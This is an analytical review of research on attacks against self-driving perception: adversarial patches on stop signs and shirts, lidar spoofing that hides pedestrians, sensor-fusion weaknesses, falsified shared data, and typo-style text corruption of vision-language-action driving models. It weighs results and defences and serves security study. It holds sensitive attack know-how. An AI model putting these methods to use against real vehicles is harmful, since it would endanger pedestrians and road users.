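Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Using only the corrected sizes raised them by about 20 points, and using only the critical range by about 28. The averages leave out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop even for an ordinary sign. YOLOv2, for example, never detected an ordinary sign more than 20 metres away, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 35 mph under hard braking.

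An average success rate can rank attacks in the wrong order. The improved FTE attack fooled YOLOv5 less often than the original RP2 attack fooled YOLOv2, but under the FTE attack the car drove through the stop sign in every run at 35 mph.

The RP2 result also shows how the tracker and the detector interact. At 25 mph, the car has to register the sign between 20 metres, where YOLOv2 first detects it, and 10 metres, where the car must brake. The car records about nine frames in the second half of that stretch. The original attack hid the sign in only 24% of them, so four detections in a row were likely. The improved attack hid it in 88%. If frames are independent, the chance of detecting the sign in all of a given four consecutive frames was then about 1 in 5,000, so the tracker almost never created a track that the attack would need to delete.

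Higher speed made violations more likely here, while ShapeShifter worked only at 10 mph. These results are compatible because ShapeShifter was strongest near the sign, where a slow car's braking decision is made, and the SysAdv patterns were strongest further away, where a fast car's is made. At 25 mph, FTE initially hid the sign from YOLOv5 only 4% of the time between 10 and 15 metres and caused no violations. The researchers had to make the pattern smoother to get one violation in ten runs.

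The finding that older attacks cause no violations depends partly on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with all three tracker settings and both braking rates. The original attack caused no violations when the car braked hard. When the car braked gently, it ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with the Apollo setting and 50% with the Autoware setting. Across all six combinations, the original attack caused violations in an average of 18% of runs, and the improved attack in 98%.

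Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a violation rate. If an attack causes no violations in ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 26%. The simulator may also make attacks look weaker than they are, because it drops detections separately in each frame. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle can hide a sign for many frames in a row, and it takes an unbroken series of misses to keep the tracker from registering the sign.

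Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, measured the effect of such unbroken gaps in detection on a small physical test car. Once the car was steadily detecting a stop sign, they used a patch to suppress detection when the car had to brake. The car failed to stop properly in 50% of trials with a gap of 0.5 seconds (7 to 8 frames), 90% with a 1-second gap, and 100% with a 3-second gap, counting late braking as a failure. The car relied on a distance reading that dropped out when the detector lost the sign, so a car with a 2-second tracker should withstand the shorter gaps better.

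### Pedestrians

Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. They added the pattern digitally to video of real scenes, measured detection rates by distance and put those rates into the simulator. The table shows how often the car hit the pedestrian with the original pattern and with the SysAdv version:

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
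|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

The average collision rate was 47% with the original pattern and 82% with the improved one. The original pattern was already dangerous to its wearer in this simulation, although its designers had not considered braking distance. The conclusion that older attacks have no effect on the whole car applies to the stop-sign tests, not to pedestrians.

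Some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern. The comparison does not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, and YOLOv2 may have detected people too late at 35 mph whatever they were wearing. With the original pattern, the collision rate was 0% for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 at 25 mph, so the car could stop for a pedestrian at that speed. The increases to 50% and 70% with the improved pattern are therefore the clearest evidence that it caused collisions.

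It is also unclear who would use such an attack, since the car would hit the person wearing the shirt. An attacker could give the shirt to someone else, or a similar pattern might appear on clothing by chance, but the simulations do not estimate how often either would happen.

### What the simulations leave out

Some cars can fall back on a stored map. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, maps stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks before its cars start driving in a new area, and the cars use these maps alongside what their sensors detect (Waymo, 2020). Shen and colleagues tested a version of their simulated car that combined camera detections with a map containing the sign. It stopped even at 10 mph, the only speed at which ShapeShifter had kept the versions without a map from stopping.

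Maps are less useful for temporary signs at roadworks or signs put up since the last update. Some cars also rely less on maps. According to the *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* section of Tesla's owner's manual, even the latest map data does not include every stop sign, so the feature relies heavily on the cameras. The car may ignore a junction if a tree or large vehicle blocks the view.

The manual makes the driver responsible for stopping. When the feature detects a stop sign, the display shows a red line where the car will stop. If the feature misses the sign, no line appears and the car does not slow down. The driver has to notice that the line is missing, which is harder than responding to a warning. The simulations do not include a driver, so they may overstate the number of violations in supervised cars, but they cannot be used to estimate by how much.

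Sensors other than cameras help more with pedestrians than with signs. Lidar measures a person's shape and distance whatever is printed on their shirt. It can also detect a stop sign's metal plate, but is less suited to reading the sign. Waymo (2021) gives the example of using lidar to check whether a stop sign in the camera image is only a reflection in a shop window. That check prevents a false positive but does not recover a sign the camera has missed. Wang and colleagues expect cross-checking between cameras and lidar to make attacks harder, but not impossible.

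Tsai and colleagues used lidar to check the camera's distance readings. When the two sensors disagreed by more than a set amount, the software corrected the camera's reading using a forecast based on recent values, because the lidar data were too noisy to replace the reading directly. The correction reduced the distance error by up to 35% in tests with strong artificial errors, and the test car stopped more reliably when a patch interfered with its camera.

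Simulators also differ from real roads in how they display an attack. Shen and colleagues compared how the ShapeShifter attack affected detection in their simulator and in 20 real drives past a printed sign. The average correlation was 0.75, which is strong but means the simulator accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the real drives. The comparison covered one attack at 10 mph.

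Wang and colleagues also designed their patterns with full knowledge of the detector, which an attacker targeting a production car usually lacks. Some production cars keep detected signs in memory for far longer than any tracker in the simulations. SysAdv therefore shows what a well-informed attacker could do to a camera-based car with a simple tracker, but not the violation rate to expect on public roads.

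### Missed and marginal stops

A violation rate counts a car that stops 10 centimetres over the line the same as one that drives through a junction at 35 mph. Shen and colleagues also measured how far past the line the car went. In their tests, this extra measurement made little difference because the car either stopped before the line or did not stop at all.

Researchers also need to establish that the attack caused the result. *Dynamic Deception* studies a group of pedestrians whose appearance makes a simulated car detect a stop sign. Since the car might also stop for the pedestrians themselves, the paper counts an attack as successful only if the car comes to a complete stop because of the false sign.

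*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides outcomes into three groups. In a safe stop the car halts before the line, in a marginal stop it halts on the line or slightly beyond it, and in a missed stop it never confirms the sign and does not brake. The simulated car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. An attacker therefore had to prevent those few detections, whereas Shen and colleagues' car could speed up again if its tracker lost the sign during braking.

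The researchers put a SysAdv patch on the sign and tested the car at 20 to 40 km/h (about 12 to 25 mph). Without the patch, the car always stopped safely. With it, the undefended car did worse at higher speeds. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops even when the researchers weakened the patch by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings, and still missed more than 10% when they matched the brightness fully.

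The AdROD defence makes it difficult to design an adversarial patch for any particular detector. While the car is driving, a second neural network uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of the detector. Each version also receives an image with the pixels shuffled within small blocks, and has learned to recognise objects in such images. An attacker who knows how the whole system works still cannot predict the random numbers.

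The defence has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten versions of the detector on every frame and treats strong disagreement between them as a possible sign of an attack. AdROD-II runs only the original detector until a tracked object disappears abruptly for three frames, then activates the other versions one at a time until one finds the object.

Neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II missed one on rare occasions, while AdROD-I missed none. AdROD-II stopped slightly further from the line at moderate speeds, but AdROD-I did better at 40 km/h because it did not have to wait for the sign to disappear.

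That wait matters more when the car processes fewer frames per second. In three frames, a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.7 metres at 20 frames per second and 6.7 metres at 5 frames per second. When Wu and colleagues reduced the perception rate to between 5 and 10 frames per second, AdROD-II had more missed and marginal stops at 40 km/h. AdROD-I still had no missed stops, and at 20 to 30 km/h both modes had almost no missed or marginal stops at any perception rate. For the undefended car, speed mattered much more than the perception rate.

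The low rates are realistic for AdROD-I, which processed only 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of a kind used in robots and vehicles, compared with 66.9 for the detector alone. AdROD-II ran at 68.7 frames per second in a separate measurement without an attack and averaged 13.9 during an attack. A carmaker would have to choose between constant protection that takes much more computing power and a mode that takes less but reacts later.

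Outdoor tests support the defence, but the results depended heavily on the camera. On a private road, the patch had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 and 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. On average, the patch hid the sign in 2.5% of frames with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. In a third-party vehicle security challenge that used a different camera, one version of the patch hid the sign in 76% of frames without the defence, 31% with AdROD-I and 35% with AdROD-II.

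The outdoor figures also raise doubts about how often the undefended car would miss its stop on a real road. At 40 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. The patch did not work until the camera was 12 metres away, so such a car would probably have confirmed the sign in time. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it would need about 18 metres, leaving only the first 2 metres of the test range to confirm the sign.

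Attackers who know about AdROD can improve their patches, though not by much in the tests so far. When Wu and colleagues designed patches against the defence itself, the share of frames in which AdROD-I lost the sign rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. A more basic weakness is that AdROD-II activates only when an object the car was already tracking disappears, so it does nothing if the patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view. Wu and colleagues suggest running the other detectors periodically to catch such cases.

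## Missed and phantom obstacles in lidar and combined sensors

A pattern printed on a shirt can hide a pedestrian from a camera but not from lidar. However, laser light from another source can erase a real object from lidar data or add one that does not exist. Researchers have used such light to hide a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h and, in a separate test, to make a self-driving vehicle crash at walking pace into an inflatable car.

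### How false returns erase or invent an object

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, called returns. If a return arrives after time t, the sensor places a point at distance d:

d = ct / 2

Here c is the speed of light, and the division by two is needed because the light travels out and back. Light reflected from an object 20 metres away returns after about 133 billionths of a second. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a cloud of points, and a detection model searches the cloud for groups of points shaped like cars or people.

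A lidar sensor cannot always distinguish its own reflections from other laser light. In an injection attack, false returns add points in the shape of an object, leading to a false positive. In a removal attack, false light overrides the real returns, so the points on a real object vanish or scatter, leading to a false negative.

A phantom obstacle causes needless braking, which is dangerous mainly when traffic is close behind. A hidden obstacle can cause a collision at full speed, because the car does not detect it and so does not slow down. This is usually worse but harder to bring about, because a removal attack, like an attack that hides a traffic sign, has to keep working until the car is too close to stop. A phantom may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few frames, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous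 Driving Vehicle*.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Earlier physical tests of these attacks had used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues tested them at up to 60 km/h on a straight, flat private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds and recorded how often a detection model missed the pedestrian.

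The tests used two recent lidars, one with pulse fingerprinting, a feature that varies the interval between pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own reflections. The table shows how often the model missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, and how often it did so in runs without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without fingerprinting: attack | No attack | Lidar with fingerprinting: attack | No attack |
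|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

For the lidar without fingerprinting, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, but at the hard-braking rate used in the previous section, the car would need about 23 metres. The model therefore kept missing the pedestrian after the car needed to start braking. If the car had started braking 10 metres away, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 45 km/h.

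The results for the lidar with fingerprinting are harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell to 50% at around 20 metres, mainly because their equipment sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light. But the model missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack, so the test shows no effect there. The attack clearly made a difference beyond 30 metres, where a car at 60 km/h still has room to stop if it detects the pedestrian. The two lidars also used different detection models, so fingerprinting is not the only possible reason their results differed.

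This experiment shows that a roadside attack can hide a person from a fast-moving lidar. A human was driving and no software controlled the brakes, so the experiment could not show whether a self-driving car would have hit the pedestrian.

In a test with an older lidar that scans in a predictable pattern, the researchers also created a phantom wall in front of the car at 60 km/h. The attack added an average of about 1,000 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall. They conclude that hard braking would be inevitable, but this test did not measure braking either.

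### A crash at walking pace

In the tests with a self-driving vehicle, Sato and colleagues used a small development platform controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable SUV. When the researchers removed the inflatable from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it.

The researchers limited the vehicle's speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. A vehicle can stop from that speed in less than 20 centimetres, so the software must have failed to react until the vehicle had almost reached the obstacle. The crash shows that a removal attack can defeat a complete driving system, not just a detection model. However, it provides little evidence about severity, because a vehicle has 144 times as much kinetic energy at 60 km/h as at 5 km/h.

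The vehicle used the older lidar, and the researchers ran the tests only at night. The vehicle's software found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, a simpler method than a neural network, so a brittle machine-learning model did not cause the crash. The points on the obstacle were missing, and a better model could have done little without them.

In the other test, the researchers created a phantom wall ahead of the vehicle as it travelled at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and stayed still while the attack lasted. This shows that a phantom can make a vehicle stop and block a road, but it does not show how a following driver would cope with sudden braking at higher speeds.

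Sato and colleagues think a similar crash at high speed is very likely to be feasible. That is a reasonable inference for a car with a vulnerable lidar and no other sensor to detect the obstacle. Such attacks may be rare, because the equipment is costly and throwing a rock is a much easier way to endanger a car. The researchers suggest that an attacker might instead want to damage the reputation of self-driving services.

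A car could also detect the attack and slow down. Removal attacks work like jamming and leave a distinctive random pattern of points, which Sato and colleagues say software should be able to recognise. An attacker could still disrupt traffic by making cars slow down, but the harm would be closer to that of a phantom obstacle than a hidden one.

### Why more accurate models can be easier to fool

Detection models that do better on ordinary driving data are not necessarily safer against false returns. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated injection and removal attacks on 195 recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset and tested nine detection models, one of which combined lidar with camera images. The injection attacks added a phantom vehicle for about three seconds at a time. The removal attacks, when they worked, erased 90% to 100% of the lidar points in the direction of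 a real vehicle.

The more accurate models were generally better at withstanding attacks that hide real obstacles, but they were more likely to report phantoms. The researchers traced the problem with phantoms to a common training method in which developers copy recorded objects into other scenes to give the model more examples. A phantom built from recorded lidar data probably looks much like one of these copies.

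These are model-level results, and the scoring rule may exaggerate the effect of removal. A detection counts only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of their combined volume. If the attack makes the model place a 4.5-metre car about 80 centimetres too far forward, it counts as a successful removal, although a self-driving car would still brake for the vehicle.

A mirror can create phantom obstacles without an attacker's laser. When a lidar pulse bounces off a mirror, hits another object and returns by the same route, the sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, which places the object behind the mirror. Fingerprinting the pulses does not help, because the returns come from the lidar's own pulses.

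*MirrorGuard* (2026) describes software that filters out such points. In nine real recordings, it removed 96.31% of the returns from a phantom vehicle and kept 99.99% of the other returns. In Sato and colleagues' tests, an attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detection model completely. If the same threshold applies to phantom vehicles, the filter removes barely enough points.

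### Following an error through the car

A false detection causes harm only if the later parts of the driving system pass the error on. In their 2025 survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues show this process in a diagram called a Systematic Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors and physical outcomes, and its arrows indicate which error can cause the next.

Some arrows have conditions, such as "lidar dominates sensor fusion". The graph also lists the requirements each error must meet to have an effect. The most important are precision (how exactly the attacker must control the error) and continuity (how long the error must last).

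For a phantom vehicle, the path has four steps:

1. False laser returns add vehicle-shaped points to the lidar data.
2. The lidar detection model reports a vehicle.
3. The combined picture of the surroundings includes the vehicle, provided that the system gives lidar more weight than the other sensors.
4. The planning module treats the vehicle as an obstacle and brakes, provided that it is close enough and lasts for a moderate time.

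The path ends at step 3 if the camera's view of an empty road overrides the lidar, or at step 4 if the phantom disappears before the tracker accepts it. The graph has a similar path for a hidden vehicle, which ends in a collision but requires high rather than medium continuity.

A phantom obstacle that appears to move can cause braking from farther away than a stationary one, because the prediction module may project its route across the car's path. But the attacker needs more precise control to move the false points consistently from one scan to the next.

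The graph shows what has to go wrong, but not how likely that is. Fifteen specialists in autonomous-vehicle security each reviewed the graph of an attack they had published or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty.

The survey also shows that researchers rarely test the condition in step 3. Only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization (how the car works out its own position) had been tested with sensor fusion.

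### Does sensor fusion protect the car?

Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish two main approaches. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before a model detects objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection model, and the system matches the results, for example by checking whether a bounding box from lidar, projected onto the camera image, overlaps enough with one from the camera.

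A system with late fusion needs a rule for objects that only one sensor detects. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on the lidar hides a pedestrian or creates a phantom in 96% of frames. The camera is not under attack. It misses a real pedestrian in 10% of frames and reports a false object at the phantom's position in 1%. If the two sensors' errors are independent, two simple rules give very different results:

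| The system reports an object if | Hidden pedestrian missed | Phantom reported |
|---|---|---|
| either sensor detects it | 10% | 96% |
| both sensors detect it | 96% | 1% |

Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle protects against collisions but leaves the car open to needless braking. Requiring both to agree reduces needless braking at the risk of missing a real obstacle. Real systems can do better by weighing each sensor's confidence, but they still have to decide what to do when the sensors disagree, so having two sensors does not in itself prevent both kinds of error.

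The main argument for fusion is that it makes attacks harder. The camera may still detect an object missing from the lidar data, so an attacker has to create matching errors in both sensors at the same place and time. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite benchmark results in which fusion made systems more resistant to attacks on one sensor. Researchers tested 55 of the 59 attacks without fusion, so the success rates for those attacks probably overstate the danger to cars that use it.

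Adding different types of sensor helps more than adding lidars. Sato and colleagues explain that lidars interfere with each other if they scan the same area, so each part of the scene probably has only one lidar covering it. Attacking that lidar could be enough to hide an obstacle or create a phantom one. Radar and cameras can cover the same area as the lidar, but cameras work less well in the dark.

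One argument against relying on fusion is that the system may give lidar too much weight. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe a frustum attack, in which false lidar points stay consistent with what the camera detects. A single camera image gives an object's direction much more reliably than its distance, so false points along the same line of sight can make a real car appear nearer or farther than it is without contradicting the image.

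Attackers can also target several sensors at once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite a physical object designed to be invisible to both camera and lidar. Khan, Islam and Hasan digitally simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar returns, and report that it can create phantom objects that the system detects with high confidence. On a real road, an attacker would have to align the two false signals while the car was moving.

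Fusion can introduce errors that a single sensor would not make. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model failed to detect a vehicle 10 metres ahead because the two sensors' data no longer matched. The researchers introduced this delay artificially but cite attacks on detection software that cause delays of more than eight seconds.

Khan, Islam and Hasan conclude that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to keep the car safe. Their examples support this but do not show that a car is safer with only one sensor. Most attacks on sensor fusion need control over several sensors or careful coordination between them, which is more than an attacker needs to fool lidar alone. The evidence favours fusion but does not establish how much it protects production cars.

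### False data from other vehicles

Vehicles can also pool their sensor data, a technique called collaborative perception that helps them detect objects hidden behind buildings or traffic. An attacker who controls one of these vehicles can send false data to the others without using a laser.

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied a subtle version of this attack. The attacker makes a real vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position in each frame, rather than adding or deleting one. Three such frames caused a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which typically led the prediction module to misplace the vehicle's expected path by 3 to 5 metres. A car in the next lane could then appear to be cutting in, or a car blocking the lane could appear to be out of the way.

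In tests on recorded drives, the researchers counted a case as dangerous if the other vehicle's predicted path came within three metres of the car under attack. Depending on the model and the attacker's knowledge, this happened in 19% to 50% of simulated drives but only 7% to 11% of real ones.

They then ran closed-loop tests in a simulator. In 9 of 12 cases, the car braked on a clear road for a phantom vehicle that seemed to be cutting in. It lost an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, in one second. That deceleration, roughly 3.3 m/s², is close to the gentle-braking rate in the previous section, so the average case was less violent than the term "hard braking" suggests. In the worst case, the car slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

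In the other ten cases, a stopped vehicle slightly blocked the lane, and the attack made the vehicle appear to be outside it. This delayed the car's decision to brake in four cases. The time left before a collision at the car's current speed fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. The researchers describe two crashes, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

Other attacks failed at different points in the driving system. In one case, the car still braked for the stopped vehicle with a comfortable safety margin. In another, the attack altered only every second frame, so the car detected the obstacle's true position in the unaltered frames and stopped safely. The planner's safety margins also prevented needless braking in one case, where the false cut-in passed through the tracking and prediction modules but was too far ahead for the planner to treat it as a close vehicle in the lane. The car continued at 23.2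 km/h.

These results do not give a crash rate for public roads. The attack needs another vehicle in a suitable position, and when the researchers repeated the test, the car did not brake on some roads where it had braked before. They also used academic software and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detection model.

Existing defences caught at most about 13% of the attacks on recorded drives, because they look for large discrepancies and each shift was small. Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed a defence that checks individual objects near the car's planned path. When set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases, it detected 58% to 84% of attacks on simulated drives and 49% to 53% on real ones. It also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

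The researchers leave open what the car should do after an alarm. If it brakes every time, false alarms will cause needless braking. It could ignore the shared data and rely on its own sensors, but it would lose track of any object that only the other vehicles can detect.

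## Attacks on models that drive directly from images and text

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, with few or no intermediate results that a person can check. Researchers therefore mostly judge an attack by how the car then drives, whereas in a modular system they can check each module's output to follow a false lidar return from the detector to the tracker and planner. In simulators, attacks on end-to-end models have caused crashes, sent cars off the road and stopped them from moving at all. Some of these models also leave the road when nobody is attacking them, which makes the harm from an attack harder to measure.

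### Why a missed object no longer shows up

Developers train an end-to-end model as a whole rather than module by module. Its parts exchange latent features, which are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person. The output is often a series of waypoints, the positions the car should reach next. A simple controller then converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration (Sun, Li and colleagues, *Beyond Crash*, 2026).

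A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end model that takes camera images and text, such as a navigation instruction. Some VLAs write a short explanation, such as "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", before they produce a path.

If a car with separate modules hits a pedestrian, an engineer can check the detector's output to see whether the detector missed the person or the planner made the error. In an end-to-end model, the latent features may have contained no trace of the pedestrian, or a trace that had too little influence on the path. The engineer can't tell which from the model's output, because both failures produce a path that runs through the pedestrian.

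Developers can add a detector to a VLA to help inspect what its image features represent. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes one that turns those internal features into labelled 3D boxes and a map of the road. But a correct box does not prove that the planning part of the model took the object into account.

### Scoring a simulated drive

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, used a common scoring system from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Route completion, R, is the percentage of the route that the car covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time. The infraction penalty, P, starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. The driving score, DS, combines the two:

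DS = R × P

A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian gets a driving score of 50, while a car that finishes and runs two red lights without hitting anyone gets 49. The driving score is therefore a poor measure of severity, and it also ignores the speed of a collision.

Researchers often report individual failures as well. The table below uses Sahu and colleagues' limits for blocked cars and wrong routes. Its definitions of leaving the road and at-fault collisions come from AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, as set out in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026).

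| Failure | What counts | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | The car hits something with its front or side | Speed, and any collision from behind |
| Leaving the road | The car touches the road edge while partly outside the lane area | Whether it clipped a kerb or went into a ditch |
| Wrong-lane driving | The car drives in a lane it should not be in | Whether traffic was coming |
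| Blocked | An object holds the car up for more than 180 seconds | Where it stopped |
| Wrong route | The car strays more than 30 metres from its route | Where it ended up |

Because at-fault collisions exclude those from behind, the count misses the main danger of attacks that make a car brake for a phantom obstacle.

### Attacks on the cameras

Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130-metre route in heavy simulated traffic. They simulated three attacks that affected only the cameras. The first imitates sound waves that shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second adds faint patterns that make detectors report objects that aren't there. The third imitates electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the image. The attacker had no access to the driving models.

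These are the results when the attacks altered every frame:

| Model and attack | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, no attack | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transfuser, blur | 65% | 11 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects (stronger version) | 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Transfuser, medium interference | 70% | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Transfuser, strong interference | 0.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
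| Interfuser, no attack | 74% | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Interfuser, blur | 9% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects (stronger version) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Interfuser, medium interference | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Interfuser, strong interference | 100% | 1 | 0 | 60 |

Transfuser completed about two thirds of its route under both blur and medium interference. It hit something 11 times under blur, while under medium interference it hit nothing but ran out of time. The driving score differs between these two runs, but it is close to zero for both the blur run and a run under strong interference, in which the car got stuck after about three metres without hitting anything.

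The blur attack did less damage when it altered fewer frames. When it altered every fourth frame, Transfuser had three collisions, and the penalty of 0.18 means one was with a pedestrian and two with vehicles. When it altered every eleventh frame, or about two a second, Transfuser still had two collisions.

The other attacks gave less regular results. A weaker version of the ghost-object attack led to a score of 23 when it altered every frame and 1 when it altered every fourth frame. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and a slight change in steering can alter the traffic the car meets later, so small differences between rows mean little.

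Interfuser has a safety controller that limits what the model can do, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's greater resistance to attacks. The controller also made Interfuser stop unnecessarily and run out of time, even without an attack.

The researchers also built a detector that compares images from three cameras and over successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had been trained on the same three attacks, and the attackers did not know about it. The researchers suggest that the car could stop safely after an alarm, though that might still give an attacker what they wanted if their only aim was to block the road.

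### Freezing and leaving the road

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AFM, an attack that makes barely visible changes to a whole camera image. An image generator converts the picture into a compact code. The attack then adjusts the code, and the process that turns it back into a picture, to disturb the driving model's internal features as much as possible. AFM concentrates these changes on the road and on the parts of the image that most influence the model.

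The researchers compared AFM with five existing attacks on SimLingo, a VLA, over ten routes in CARLA. The attacks altered one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route with no failures. The off-road figures are averages of the rate on each route, and the blocked figures are the share of routes on which the car got stuck.

| Attack | Average route completed | Average off-road rate | Average collisions | Routes on which the car was blocked |
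|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| DiffAttack | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 11% | 26% | 1.4 | 50% |
| AFM | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| PGD | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| FGSM | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |

Under NCF the car never set off and so hit nothing, yet NCF is the most effective attack if judged by route completion alone. The number of collisions rises in the same order as the distance completed, partly because a car that gets further has more chances to hit something.

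Zeng and colleagues describe freezing as a low-severity failure and leaving the road as a high-severity one. Rating freezing as low-severity is reasonable when a car stalls at the start of its route, but it would be wrong for a car that freezes on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. They also present AFM as especially destructive, which fits its off-road rate, but FGSM, a much cruder and more visible attack, caused nearly twice as many collisions.

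AFM needs access to the part of the driving model that processes images, but Zeng and colleagues argue that an attacker could succeed knowing little more than that this part is a Transformer, a common type of neural network. Their transfer tests on single images give limited support for this. Images designed against SimLingo succeeded against Transfuser only 13% of the time. AFM images designed against Transfuser succeeded against SimLingo 47% of the time, but all six attacks had success rates between 45% and 51%, so SimLingo may be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance.

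### Corrupted text

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked the text input of two NVIDIA VLAs, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, without altering the camera images. They changed capitalisation, scrambled words and added wrong characters while keeping the meaning recognisable, so that "turn left at the lights" might become "tUrn lfet at teh ligths". Faulty speech recognition could produce similar errors without an attacker.

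The study's highest success rate was 89%, for changing how Alpamayo 1's written explanation described the relation between the car and an object. The researchers tried up to 100 corruptions of each prompt on recorded scenes and counted an attack as successful if any one of them worked. With the same limit on tries, they shifted the planned path by the metre required for success in 34% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5.

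They then ran closed-loop tests on 50 clips in AlpaSim, with a single random corruption at each step. An attack succeeded if it increased the car's distance from its reference position by more than 0.5 metres for at least four consecutive steps. Setting a higher threshold lowers the success rate considerably:

| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 72% | 48% |
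| 1 metre | 58% | 34% |
| 2 metres | 44% | 26% |
| 3 metres | 32% | 20% |

Three metres is close to the width of a traffic lane, whereas a car that shifts half a metre may stay safely in its lane. The headline rate of 72% is therefore not a crash rate. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions.

Small errors can grow during a closed-loop test. NVIDIA notes that developers mostly train VLAs by comparing their outputs with recorded driving, without considering how those outputs affect the surroundings. A model trained this way gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

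The written explanation often changed a lot while the car's path barely changed, and the path sometimes changed while the explanation stayed much the same. Engineers therefore cannot use the explanation in place of the missing detector output.

A simple filter that corrected spelling and removed stray characters cut the success rate for changing the explanation as a whole from 84% to 43%. Malicious instructions in clean text also had little effect on the models, so the attack depended more on the corruption of the text than on its instructions.

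### When the car leaves the road without an attack

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and that it left less often under some attacks. An attack that changes the path of a car already heading off the road may happen to keep it on, so they do not take this result as a sign that corrupted text makes the car safer.

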